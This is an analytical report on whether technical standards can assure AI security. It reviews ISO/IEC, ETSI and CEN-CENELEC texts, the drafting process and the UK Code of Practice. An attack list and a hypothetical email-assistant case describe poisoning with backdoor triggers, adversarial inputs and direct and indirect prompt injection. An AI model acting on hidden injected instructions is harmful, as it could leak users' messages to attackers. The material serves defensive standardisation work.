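# Can technical standards assure the security of AI systems?

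## What AI security standards are and what assurance means

An AI security standard sets out how an organisation should protect an AI system, its data and its model against deliberate attack. Most texts written specifically for this purpose appeared in 2026 or are still in draft, but buyers, regulators and courts have started to rely on them. This raises the question of how much protection a system has when its maker follows one. A secure system can still treat job applicants unfairly or give dangerous advice, and other standards deal with those problems.

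A technical standard sets rules or characteristics for repeated use. Its drafters must reach consensus, meaning broad agreement without sustained opposition on anything important, and a recognised standards body must then approve it. The main international bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes computing standards jointly with ISO, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Europe has ETSI, which covers telecommunications and computing, and CEN and CENELEC, which work together on AI.

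These bodies also issue technical specifications, which contain detailed requirements, as standards do, but are published faster and with less formal approval. A specification can become a standard. ETSI's AI security standard, EN 304 223, began as a specification called TS 104 223. The text then went to a ballot of national standards bodies, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British programme that helps organisations follow and join standards work.

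### How a standard is made

A national standards body usually proposes a new standard, or in Europe the European Commission asks for one. If the members accept the proposal, a committee hands it to a working group of experts, who write and debate drafts. The draft then goes out for enquiry. Each national body collects comments from companies and the public in its country, votes, and sends the comments back. The working group revises the text, and the national bodies take a final vote. ISO and IEC also circulate a committee draft before the enquiry.

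ISO/IEC 27090, a guide to attacks on AI systems, shows how long a standard can take to develop. Work on it began in 2022, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a practitioners' reference page. ISO/IEC closed the ballot on the committee draft on 21 March 2024. The ISO/IEC project record shows that voting at the enquiry stage ended on 10 July 2025 and that the final draft followed in March 2026. ISO/IEC (2026) published the standard on 14 October 2026, about four years after work began. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives a shorter span, 18 to 36 months, as common, and considers even that too long to keep up with AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. A blog post, ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, attributes the delay to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree. That effort is also what makes the standard acceptable to so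 many parties, so it would be hard to remove the delay without losing some of that acceptance.

European standards bodies have already changed their procedure to meet a legal deadline. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, leaves much technical detail to standards, and the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write them. Their joint committee, JTC 21, fell behind. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measures that the two organisations' technical boards took in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry result was positive, there would be no final vote, and comments from the enquiry would be left for the next version of the standard. A national body that finds a gap in a draft during the enquiry may therefore see the standard published without a fix. CEN and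 CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary.

The enquiry is fairly short. Countries had 12 weeks to vote and comment on the AI Act's quality-management standard, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The enquiry on prEN 18282, the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity ("pr" marks a draft), opened on 7 May 2026, according to ISS's *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (2026), a Serbian catalogue entry. DIN (2026), the German standards body, published the draft on 15 May and took comments until 15 July.

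Formally, many people can take part. JTC 21 has over 300 experts from more than 20 countries, according to *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026). EU law recognises certain organisations as speaking for small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. These organisations are only observers on the main committee, but their experts have the same rights as any others in the working groups, and the organisations can attach an opinion to a draft for every voter to see during the ballot (CEN-CENELEC slides for committee officers, 2026).

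Using those rights takes time and money. ITU, drawing on a study by Roberts and Ziosi at the Oxford Martin School, reports that staff of big technology companies attend for up to 80 hours a week, while civil-society groups, small firms and many delegations from the Global South cannot afford to take part.

Outsiders see little of the drafting. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to run, describes all ongoing projects as confidential. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission has said that JTC 21 shares its minutes and list of participants only among the participants. The Commission cited data protection and copyright as the reasons for restricting the minutes. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more open (European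 Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Three kinds of standard

Standards differ in what they cover. A management-system standard covers how an organisation governs its work. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known one for AI, requires an organisation to assign roles, run a process for handling risks and keep improving at each stage of development. A company can meet it without anyone testing its models by attacking them.

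A baseline standard lists the minimum measures that every organisation in its scope should take. One example is EN 304 223, which ETSI (2026) announced on 14 January 2026 as a set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, from design to end of life.

A test standard describes how to measure a property of a system, so that two laboratories can test the same model and compare results. The ISO/IEC 24029 series does this for the robustness of neural networks, which is how well they keep working when their inputs change. Mavroyiannos and colleagues collected 886 standards from five committees for an EU research project on AI in safety-critical equipment. They judged 28 published standards relevant and chose two for close study, parts 1 and 2 of ISO/IEC 24029. Robustness is only partly a security property. A network that works well despite blur and noise may still fail when an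 attacker searches for a change that breaks it. A broader series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, was still in development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité.

### The attacks

Most of the attacks that AI security standards cover exploit how AI systems learn from data and respond to inputs. These descriptions follow the definitions in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), and the examples are illustrative.

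- Data poisoning means tampering with the data that a model learns from. An attacker might plant mislabelled pictures on websites from which a developer is known to collect images. The draft also counts tampering with data that the system looks up while it is running.
- Model poisoning means altering the model itself, for instance its parameters or a ready-made component that the developer builds on. The attacker can leave a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger.
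- An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes the system behave very differently. A noise pattern that a person would hardly notice can lead an image classifier to report the wrong object.
- In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the system instructions that turn it against its intended use, for example by typing them into a chatbot.
- In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides such instructions in a document or web page that the system later reads. The user may never see them.
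- Model theft means copying a model, or enough of it to be useful. A thief can take the files, or can send the model a great many queries and work from the answers.
- Extraction of training data means recovering information about the training data from the model's outputs, such as a passage from a medical record. A milder form, membership inference, reveals only whether a particular record was in the data.

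Stolen passwords and unpatched servers threaten AI systems as they do any others, but prEN 18282 leaves them to conventional cybersecurity standards. An organisation that follows only the AI-specific text therefore addresses only some of the threats it faces. ISO27001security points out that ISO/IEC 27090 largely leaves out accidents, as well as insiders at the organisations that develop and use AI.

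### Assurance as a chain

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system meets stated claims. Someone makes a claim about the system, and a requirement specifies what the organisation must do or show to support it. The organisation then produces evidence that it met the requirement, and an independent party checks that evidence.

A hypothetical company sells an assistant that reads a customer's incoming email and drafts replies. It claims that outsiders cannot get the assistant to leak the customer's other messages by sending it emails. The standard it follows requires a test against indirect prompt injection, so the company sends the assistant 500 emails with hidden instructions. None of them works, and the company keeps the records. An outside auditor reads the records and signs off.

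Any link in this can give way:

1. The claim rests on a threat model, a statement of which attackers, with what access and resources, the system should withstand. This one leaves out an attacker who can edit the shared documents that the assistant also reads.
2. The requirement is loose. "Test against indirect prompt injection" does not settle how many attacks to try, how skilled the testers should be or how many failures are too many.
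3. The evidence is thinner than it looks. If the 500 attempts were independent, zero successes rules out, at 95% confidence, only a true success rate above about 0.6%. At that rate an attacker who sent 10,000 emails would get through about 60 times. The calculation also assumes that attackers write the kind of email the testers wrote, whereas a serious attacker would study the defence and try something else. And the company may have changed the underlying model since the test.
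4. The auditor may have confirmed that the records exist without asking whether the tests were any good, or may know too little about AI to judge. ISO and IEC have a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, on the competence of auditors of AI management systems.

Strength in one part of the assurance process does not make up for weakness in another. For example, if an auditor carefully checks the wrong tests, the buyer knows little more about the system's security than before the audit.

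This is also why assurance differs from a guarantee. A guarantee would rule out every successful attack, while assurance gives stronger or weaker reason to expect that attacks of a stated kind will fail. The text of prEN 18282 states that it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". Publicity can make stronger claims. In the press release for EN 304 223, the chair of the responsible ETSI committee said that the work lets organisations have "full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design. The standard does not include this remark, but many buyers will read only the announcement.

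### The main documents in late 2026

Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and none of the four documents below is binding by itself. The EU's AI Act provides for an intermediate case, the harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

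EN 18286, which covers quality management, became the first harmonised standard for the AI Act on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It is separate from the similarly numbered prEN 18282. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists cybersecurity among the areas that further standards will cover.

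| Document | Issuing body | Date | Kind | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | 2023 | Management-system standard | Voluntary; not harmonised under the AI Act |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | ETSI | Announced January 2026 | Baseline standard | Voluntary; not harmonised under the AI Act |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC | October 2026 | Guidance on threats and countermeasures | Voluntary; not harmonised under the AI Act |
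| prEN 18282 | CEN and CENELEC | Draft of May 2026; publication planned for 12 January 2027 | Security measures and tests for high-risk AI systems | Draft; written to support the AI Act, not yet harmonised |

The technical boards wanted the AI Act standards to be available by the end of 2026, but the planned date for prEN 18282 is just after that. Until then, the EU will have no finished standard for the AI Act's security requirements, and companies preparing for them will have to work from a draft that may still change.

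### What interviews and workshops can show

Much of the evidence on how people judge these standards comes from interviews, workshops and written consultations. These methods are good for learning the range of views and the reasons behind them. They are also useful for learning facts that only insiders know, such as why a committee dropped a requirement or what a small firm skipped when it prepared for an audit. JTC 21's minutes are closed to the public, so a member's account may be the only one available. But these methods cannot show how common a view is. Researchers choose interviewees for what they know, and people decide for themselves whether to answer a consultation, often because they have something to gain or lose, so 12 out of 20 interviewees does not mean 60% of the industry. Similarly, the figure of 80 hours a week is a maximum and does not show how much a typical participant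 works. Interviews also cannot establish whether a standard prevents attacks. A security manager may sincerely believe that certification made the company safer, but testing this would require comparing breach records from organisations that follow the standard with records from similar organisations that do not.

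## The case that standards give a sound baseline

The UK government, ETSI, ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) and CETaS (a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute in London) all hold that standards can already do a lot for AI security. They argue that many weaknesses of AI systems are familiar, that a shared minimum prevents the common failures, and that shared terms let buyers demand evidence. By this reasoning, if many organisations now do less than the minimum, bringing them up to it would help even if the standard did not stop every attack.

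An intruder who steals an administrator's password can read everything the email assistant has stored without writing any hidden instructions. The intruder can also steal the model's files or poison its training data. Attacks that seem specific to AI can therefore begin with an ordinary break-in, and there are long-established defences against break-ins, such as requiring a second factor at login, installing security patches promptly, and limiting each account to the access it needs.

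A shared minimum matters more when several firms contribute to a product. A bank may buy a chatbot from a small vendor that builds on a large developer's model and adds data from another source. A weakness at any of these firms can affect the bank's customers, and the bank cannot inspect them all. If each firm meets the same minimum, the bank has less to check. In February 2024 slides, the UK government called standards an "effective lever" for spreading good practice. Its May 2024 consultation paper, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, argued for agreeing the baseline with other countries, which makes sense because software crosses borders easily.

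A standard lets buyers ask a seller for a particular document or test record. Without shared terms, they can ask only whether a product is secure, and every seller will say yes. Sellers may benefit too. AI News' *Meeting new ETSI standard AI security* argues that audit trails, clear roles and openness about suppliers give a company a defensible position in future regulatory audits. This helps the company with regulators, but whether it also keeps attackers out depends on what the records contain.

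### What ENISA and CETaS found missing

ENISA's *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023) surveyed existing, draft and planned standards and looked for gaps. Cybil Portal's summary, *Cybersecurity of AI and Standarisation* (2023), says the standards bodies appear to worry that people know too little about applying existing techniques to AI threats. If they are right, much of the shortage is in know-how. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, already has a process for finding and treating risks, but it needs guidance on applying that process to a model and its training data.

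ENISA did not think that adapting old standards would be enough. The gaps it named included traceability, the ability to follow data and components through a system's life, and the features of machine learning itself. A law firm's blog post, *ENISA identifies gaps in approaches to the cybersecurity of AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023), reports that ENISA also called for clearer AI terms, research where immature technology holds standards back, and standards for the tools and skills of those who carry out conformity assessment. ISO/IEC 42006 has since met part of this last demand, though only for audits of management systems.

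A year later, CETaS's *Towards Secure AI* (2024), by Powell, Stockwell, Sharadjaya and Boyes, reached a similar view. It concluded that many of the challenges in securing AI systems are not new and that updates to existing cybersecurity standards can resolve them. It made exceptions for AI supply chains and for the threats that came with generative AI, which it described as new and fast-changing. Standards bodies had started to address AI attacks, but their work was at an early stage.

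"Many" does not mean "most", and the finding is about kinds of problem, not how much harm each kind does. If ten weaknesses were familiar and one was new, the new one could still account for half the losses.

CETaS recommended that governments support standards bodies more strongly and make crucial standards accessible to the people who have to implement them. It also wanted more research on attacks against AI, so that future standards would offer robust and specific defences as well as lists of vulnerabilities.

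These judgements date from March 2024, and several of the gaps have since narrowed. ETSI publishes its standards free of charge, so anyone can now read a baseline standard for AI. EN 304 223 covers generative AI and has a principle on supply chains. ISO/IEC 27090 added guidance on countermeasures in October 2026. There has been less progress on the demand for robust and specific defences. The introduction to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) describes its principles and provisions as "high-level" and leaves worked examples to a companion guide, TR 104 128. A guide can show developers how others filter inputs, but it cannot supply a reliable defence that researchers have yet to find.

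### From British guidelines to a European standard

EN 304 223 began as advice in November 2023, when the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, published guidelines for secure AI development. Nineteen international partners endorsed them. According to *NCSC publishes guidelines on secure AI system development*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the agency wrote the guidelines because AI systems face existing threats as well as new ones.

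The government drafted a code based on the guidelines, consulted on it from May to August 2024, and published the final version on 31 January 2025 as the voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. Officials always intended it as the basis for an international standard. They chose ETSI to develop the standard because industry has a key role there, its standards are free, and its process is usually fast.

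ETSI's experts reviewed the text before issuing it as TS 104 223. According to the NCSC's slides, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, the later upgrade to a full standard was meant to align it with the EU's AI Act. ETSI put the September 2025 draft to a combined enquiry and vote, and the final version is dated December 2025, about two years after the guidelines. In a trade-press report, *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, IDM says that the vote by national standards bodies gives the text authority across global markets. But only European bodies vote on a European Standard, so a buyer in Japan or Brazil has no particular reason to defer to them.

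### The duties in EN 304 223

The standard groups 13 principles into five phases of a system's life. Their titles are almost the same as in the British Code, with "your AI system" changed to "the AI system". The last column below shows whom the Code mainly addresses under each principle.

| Phase | Principle | Main addressees |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of AI security threats and risks | Developers, system operators, data custodians |
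| | 2. Design for security as well as functionality and performance | Developers, system operators |
| | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, system operators |
| | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, system operators |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, system operators, data custodians |
| | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, system operators |
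| | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, system operators, data custodians |
| | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers |
| | 9. Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation | Developers, system operators |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | Developers, system operators |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain security updates, patches and mitigations | Developers, system operators |
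| | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Developers, system operators |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers, system operators |

Each principle has numbered provisions. Those that use "shall" are requirements, and those that use "should" are recommendations. An organisation must meet every requirement to adhere to the Code.

The UK government's Code sets requirements for developers, system operators and data custodians. Developers, who create or adapt a model or system, have to keep an audit trail, separate their development environments from the rest of the network, test what they release and limit attacks through the interfaces they offer to customers. System operators, who deploy a system in their own infrastructure or for a client, have to test it beforehand, log what it and its users do, and explain in writing why they chose any poorly documented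 or poorly secured model. Data custodians, who control permissions for the data and look after its integrity, have to make sure that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. A hospital that trains a model on its own scans and runs it on its own machines may well hold all three. A company that resells other people's models without developing or deploying them probably falls outside the Code, even if it is the only supplier the customer deals with.

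Provision 2.6 of the Code shows how the baseline is supposed to work. When an AI system connects to other systems, its permissions there must be "only provided as required for functionality", and someone must assess the risk. Security engineers call this least privilege, a principle that predates chatbots by decades. An email assistant, for example, may need to read a customer's inbox and save drafts, but not to send or delete messages. If a hidden instruction takes control of an assistant with only those permissions, the assistant may save a strange draft, which the customer can notice and discard. If the assistant can also send mail, it may send the customer's messages to the attacker. The provision is about the best example for the baseline view because it reduces the harm from prompt injection even without progress on preventing it.

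Provision 8.2.1, which is specific to machine learning, says developers should record the source of their training data, such as "the URL of the scraped page", and when they obtained it. If a researcher reports that somebody planted false entries on a public website between 3 and 9 March, a developer with these records can check whether its copy dates from that week. A developer without them may have to guess, or retrain the model to be safe. The records partly address ENISA's complaint about traceability, but they don't prevent poisoning, and the Code says developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". The provision is also a recommendation (a "should"), so a developer can skip it and still meet every requirement.

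The same distinction weakens the argument about buyers. The UK government's Code requires developers to tell system operators about threats they cannot resolve, and to publish cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that others can check that a component is authentic. But it only recommends that developers pass on their design documentation and test findings, so a developer can follow the Code and still refuse to show a customer the test results. The customer can insist on them in the contract, and the standard makes that demand easier to word, but a small firm buying from a very large one may be refused.

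### Who supported the Code, and who objected

The UK government often cites its consultation as proof of support. It received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations, according to *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). Of the individuals who responded, 44% worked in cybersecurity or IT and 20% were academics. Many responses came from trade bodies writing for their members, so the number of firms represented is unknown. Two responses came from other parts of the UK government.

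Of the 116 who answered the main question, 80% agreed with the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, 11% disagreed and 9% did not know. Support for including each of the original 12 principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

These high figures come from people who chose to reply, and they measure agreement with a policy. The most popular principle, at 90%, was raising staff awareness, which few security professionals would oppose. Fewer respondents, 45%, said the Code had enough detail to help improve the security of AI systems, while 32% said it did not and 23% did not know. The UK government incorrectly called the 45% a majority and gave the level of support as one reason for not adding more detailed provisions. It did commission an implementation guide from Kainos, a technology company.

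The consultation is also not evidence of European support for the text, which is now a European Standard. Only 72 respondents disclosed where their organisation had its headquarters, and 7% of those, about five, were in Europe outside the UK. European countries could later comment and vote on the text through their national standards bodies.

Some objectors saw no need for a new standard, while others wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory at once. A few respondents were confused by the number of cyber codes the government was producing, and some wanted it to work through other standards bodies. Only 32 people gave reasons for their answer to the main question, for or against, so each of these positions came from a small number of people. The UK government told those who wanted binding rules that support for its own approach was strong enough to continue with it.

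Cost was a more common concern. Of the 65 organisations that answered the question, 62% expected financial or other effects from implementing the baseline, but very few supplied figures, even though the question asked for data. The government replied that it believed a successful attack would cost more than good security. That comparison is incomplete because an attack might not happen, and the measures might not stop it if it did. If the measures cost £50,000 and a successful attack would cost £1 million, the measures save money only if they cut the chance of a successful attack by more than five percentage points. Nobody in the consultation estimated that reduction.

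Consultation comments strengthened some parts of the text and weakened others. They led to the principle on end of life, and the release of hashes went from a recommendation to a requirement. The draft also had four provisions on red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. Some respondents found these too prescriptive and noted that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. The UK government reduced them to a general duty to test before deployment and a recommendation to use independent testers. It also announced that continuous monitoring of infrastructure had become a requirement, but the published Code uses "should" for that provision.

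### How much of AI security is ordinary cybersecurity

Statements from the NCSC in late 2026 appear to strongly support the baseline view. Its 24 November post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), covers attackers who use AI agents to break into organisations. The agency found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026) and judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). Three weeks earlier, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had attributed the danger to vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find at scale (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*,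 2026).

But these attacks used AI, while the dispute here concerns attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning a model or hijacking a chatbot. The statement is good evidence that basic security still works against much faster attackers. It supports the baseline view indirectly, because AI systems also run on servers that are protected by passwords and patches and exposed to the same criminals. It cannot show that basic security would stop someone who attacks through the model itself.

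Counting known incidents would not settle the question either, because some attacks on AI leave little trace. A thief who copies a model by sending it ordinary-looking queries may go undetected, whereas ransomware victims receive a ransom demand. Any count of reported incidents will therefore over-represent familiar attacks.

The NCSC itself treats machine learning as a special case. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* summarises a paper in which the agency says machine learning has a larger attack surface (more places where an attacker can try to get in) than traditional software, partly because of rapid development, very large models and heavy use of open-source components. The UK government's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence*, an assessment commissioned before the consultation, also separated ordinary software vulnerabilities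 from those specific to AI. Drawing on two literature reviews and interviews with experts, it warned that traditional security practices might not be enough.

The two groups differ most clearly in whether a repair exists. In a classic database attack, a visitor types a command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the visitor's text, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model summarising an email receives its instructions and the email as one stream of text. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to ignore commands in the email and by filtering suspicious wording, but they cannot separate the instructions from the email as cleanly.

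The Code allows for vulnerabilities that developers cannot fix. It calls for patches only "where possible", and developers need contingency plans for cases where no update is available. Under principle 3, the UK government also reminds readers that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" after they have applied controls. Buyers who read this should understand that the baseline does not solve prompt injection.

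The claim that AI security is mostly ordinary cybersecurity holds up well for the infrastructure around a model and the permissions people give it, but it is weak for the model's own behaviour. How actual losses from the two compare is not known, and the answer will differ between systems. Ordinary cybersecurity may cover nearly all the risk for an internal tool that only staff can reach, but the model's own behaviour matters more for an agent that reads messages from strangers all day.

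Like prEN 18282, the British Code relies on other texts for many of the ordinary security measures, and the government presents it as an addendum to a separate code for software. ETSI lists ISO/IEC 27001 as a reference that may be useful but is not required for conformance with EN 304 223. A seller could therefore meet EN 304 223 without holding the general security certificate that many buyers would assume it has, so buyers who also want that certificate would need to ask for it.

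Another difficulty is the speed of patching. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". If attackers can exploit a published flaw within hours, how quickly a company patches it matters as much as whether it does. The UK government's Code requires developers to provide patches and operators to deliver them, but sets no deadline for either, so a company can take three months and still meet the provision.

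## The case for standardising settled practice only

A committee could easily write a patching deadline into a standard, and the deadline might still make sense in ten years. A list of the hidden instructions that an email assistant must resist would go out of date much sooner, because attackers can reword their emails at any time. Some researchers therefore want ISO, IEC and other formal standards bodies to standardise only what practitioners already agree on, and to leave technical detail that changes quickly to industry consortia and government AI institutes.

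In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi argue that formal standards bodies should work only on well-established problems, which they call "trailing-edge". They call new, unsettled problems "leading-edge". In security, limiting what a system can access is a trailing-edge problem, while measuring a model's resistance to prompt injection is still a leading-edge one.

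### Fifty interviews about fairness

The evidence comes from 50 semi-structured interviews. Roberts and Ziosi chose interviewees to cover as many different positions as they could, including people who write standards in formal bodies, people in competing organisations such as business consortia, and people in government and companies who use standards. Committee members know how the process works, but they have a stake in producing more standards. One interviewee said that to some of them "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

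ISO supported the research with a grant. The conclusions would keep ISO away from the newest problems but leave it a secure role, so they don't obviously favour it. The paper rarely reports how many interviewees held a given view.

The case study was fairness in large language models, the type of model used in chatbots. Interviewees generally agreed that international standards could help make these models fairer, but described four problems.

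Few organisations adopt international AI standards, although some have begun to use ISO/IEC 42001. Interviewees blamed low adoption on weak incentives and an overwhelming number of options. Government AI institutes and consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum add to these options by publishing guidance and tests that serve much the same purpose as standards. The overlap also lets a company choose the rules that suit it best.

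Fairness also raises questions of value, which technical committees have little practice in answering. One ISO/IEC report avoids these questions by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy. Values and laws also differ between countries. The American four-fifths rule flags possible discrimination when a group's selection rate falls below 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. One interviewee said that a system built on this rule would be illegal in the UK.

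The third problem was that participating is difficult. Costs keep out many small firms and civil-society groups, and newcomers need a long time to learn the process. One interviewee estimated that it takes more than 18 months to feel comfortable in it.

Finally, standards are slow to develop. Researchers know a good deal about correcting bias in a system that sorts job applications into two piles, but language models write free text for many purposes and change often, and experts do not agree about them enough to develop a standard. Efforts to widen participation have slowed committees further, because newcomers reopened questions that members had nearly settled.

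Roberts and Ziosi considered two other remedies before recommending a division of labour. New organisations could replace the formal bodies, as happened with the internet, where ISO's standards lost out to those of the Internet Engineering Task Force. But companies needed internet standards to make their machines work together, and they have less reason to write strict rules about harm to other people. The formal bodies could instead work faster, but Roberts and Ziosi think this would weaken the consensus behind their standards and still leave them slower than a consortium.

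Formal standards would then set the general rules, and documents that can be produced more quickly would supply the detail. A standard for the size and strength of a shipping container is enough to build and test one. An AI standard can require an evaluation, but the developer still needs a current method for carrying it out. Roberts and Ziosi suggest that benchmarks from MLCommons, an engineering consortium, could form part of that method.

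### What carries over to security

Of the findings, those about institutions apply most directly to security standards. A security standard goes through the same kind of committee and ballot as a fairness standard, so a long learning curve or a slow vote affects both.

The problem of values applies only partly to security. No country's law requires an email assistant to leak messages, and experts from different countries can usually agree on what counts as a successful attack. They may still disagree about how many successful attacks to tolerate and how much inconvenience users should accept for safety.

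Adoption depends on who loses from an attack. Roberts and Ziosi place ISO/IEC 27001 among the standards that address harm to others and so need outside pressure to be adopted. That classification fits a leak of customers' emails, which mostly harms the customers and the people who wrote to them. It fits model theft less well, because the developer bears much of the loss and so has its own reasons to prevent it.

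The problem of speed is probably worse in security than in language model fairness, because an attacker can study the standard and look for a way round it. If a standard contained 200 test emails, an attacker could buy a copy and write a different one. On the other hand, security has more settled practice than fairness does. Access control, patching and logging are decades old, so a standard limited to settled practice would still have plenty in it.

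### How long the standards took

Roberts and Ziosi, like ITU, estimate that a standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop. Three recent AI security texts show how much that time depends on the starting point.

| Text | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | 2022 | October 2026 | About 4 years |
| prEN 18282 | November 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 26 months |
| EN 304 223, counted from the British Code | January 2025 | December 2025 | 11 months |
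| EN 304 223, counted from the NCSC's guidelines | November 2023 | December 2025 | 25 months |

The start date for prEN 18282 comes from DIN's project record, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Another entry in DIN's catalogue puts it a month earlier.

ETSI needed only 11 months to turn the British Code into EN 304 223 because the UK government had already written the text and consulted on it, leaving little more than review, adaptation and approval. Counted from the earlier British guidelines, EN 304 223 took almost as long as prEN 18282 is due to take. The bigger difference is that companies could use the guidelines and the Code as soon as each came out, while JTC 21's working drafts stayed confidential until the enquiry opened in May 2026. This supports publishing informal guidance quickly and standardising it later.

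The draft of prEN 18282 also went to enquiry more than eight months after the due date of 27 August 2025 given in the CEN-CENELEC project entry. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) gives part of the reason. The Commission reviewed a working draft in late 2025 and asked for a series of improvements before it could qualify as a harmonised standard, and the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite.

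The Commission attributed the delays across the AI Act standards largely to a shortage of technical expertise. Slides on the Council of the EU's website add that many of the experts who joined the committee were new to drafting standards. A post on the adamleonsmith Substack newsletter argues that the regulator wants standards in areas with no existing state of the art, which is Roberts and Ziosi's point about the leading edge. But the post also weakens that point a little, because the European cement standard has been under revision for over a decade even though cement does not change very quickly. Some of the delay must come from the procedure itself.

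AI has changed a great deal in the time these texts took to write. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. At that rate, if the best models had a time horizon of one hour when a committee started work, they would reach 32 hours (five doublings) by the time it published 18 months later, or about 1,000 hours (ten doublings) if it took 36 months.

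But a time horizon measures capability, mostly in software work, not how often attackers will strike or how easily they can hijack a model. The risk of an attack also depends on who wants to carry it out, what access they have and how good the defences are, and defenders can use the better models too. The NCSC found in November 2026 that attackers with AI agents were still exploiting familiar weaknesses, so a 32-fold rise in capability need not make a security standard 32 times more out of date.

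Capability affects what a standard has to cover. An assistant that can work alone for a day will read more messages from strangers than one that drafts a single reply, and it will probably hold more permissions, so a hijacker could do more with it. A threat model written in 2024 might therefore miss much of the danger in a 2026 product, even if the advice to limit permissions still holds.

### The shortcut of October 2025

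In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to catch up by having a small group finish six delayed drafts and by dropping the final vote after a positive enquiry. They argued that the process remained open because the working groups would see each draft for final comments and all stakeholders could still respond to the enquiry. Immediately after publication, JTC 21 was to start on the next version, which would deal with the enquiry comments.

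Leaders of several AI standards projects objected within days. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that they asked to restore the consensus-building process and said that drafting groups of handpicked experts went against CEN and CENELEC's internal rules. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a commentary by the law firm CMS, reports that CEN-CENELEC relied on existing rules to shorten the procedure. Both claims could be right, since the rules may let the boards skip a vote but not choose the drafters.

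CMS says the fast-tracked drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias, so the small group probably did not write prEN 18282. The decision about comments could matter more for security. A national body might notice in summer 2026 that the draft lacks a test for some kind of attack. If the shortcut applies to this standard and the next version takes 18 months, companies would follow a text with a known gap from January 2027 until mid-2028.

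Delay does harm too, because companies without a finished standard must work out for themselves what the law expects. The Commission also promised to check each AI Act draft before its enquiry, which should catch some mistakes. Even so, the objectors have the stronger argument about serious gaps. The boards could have let the working groups fix those before publication and postponed the remaining comments, but the announcement does not distinguish between the two.

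### Who writes the standards

Some critics worry more about the companies that dominate the process than about its speed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies (54 people) or consultancies (24 people), as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*.

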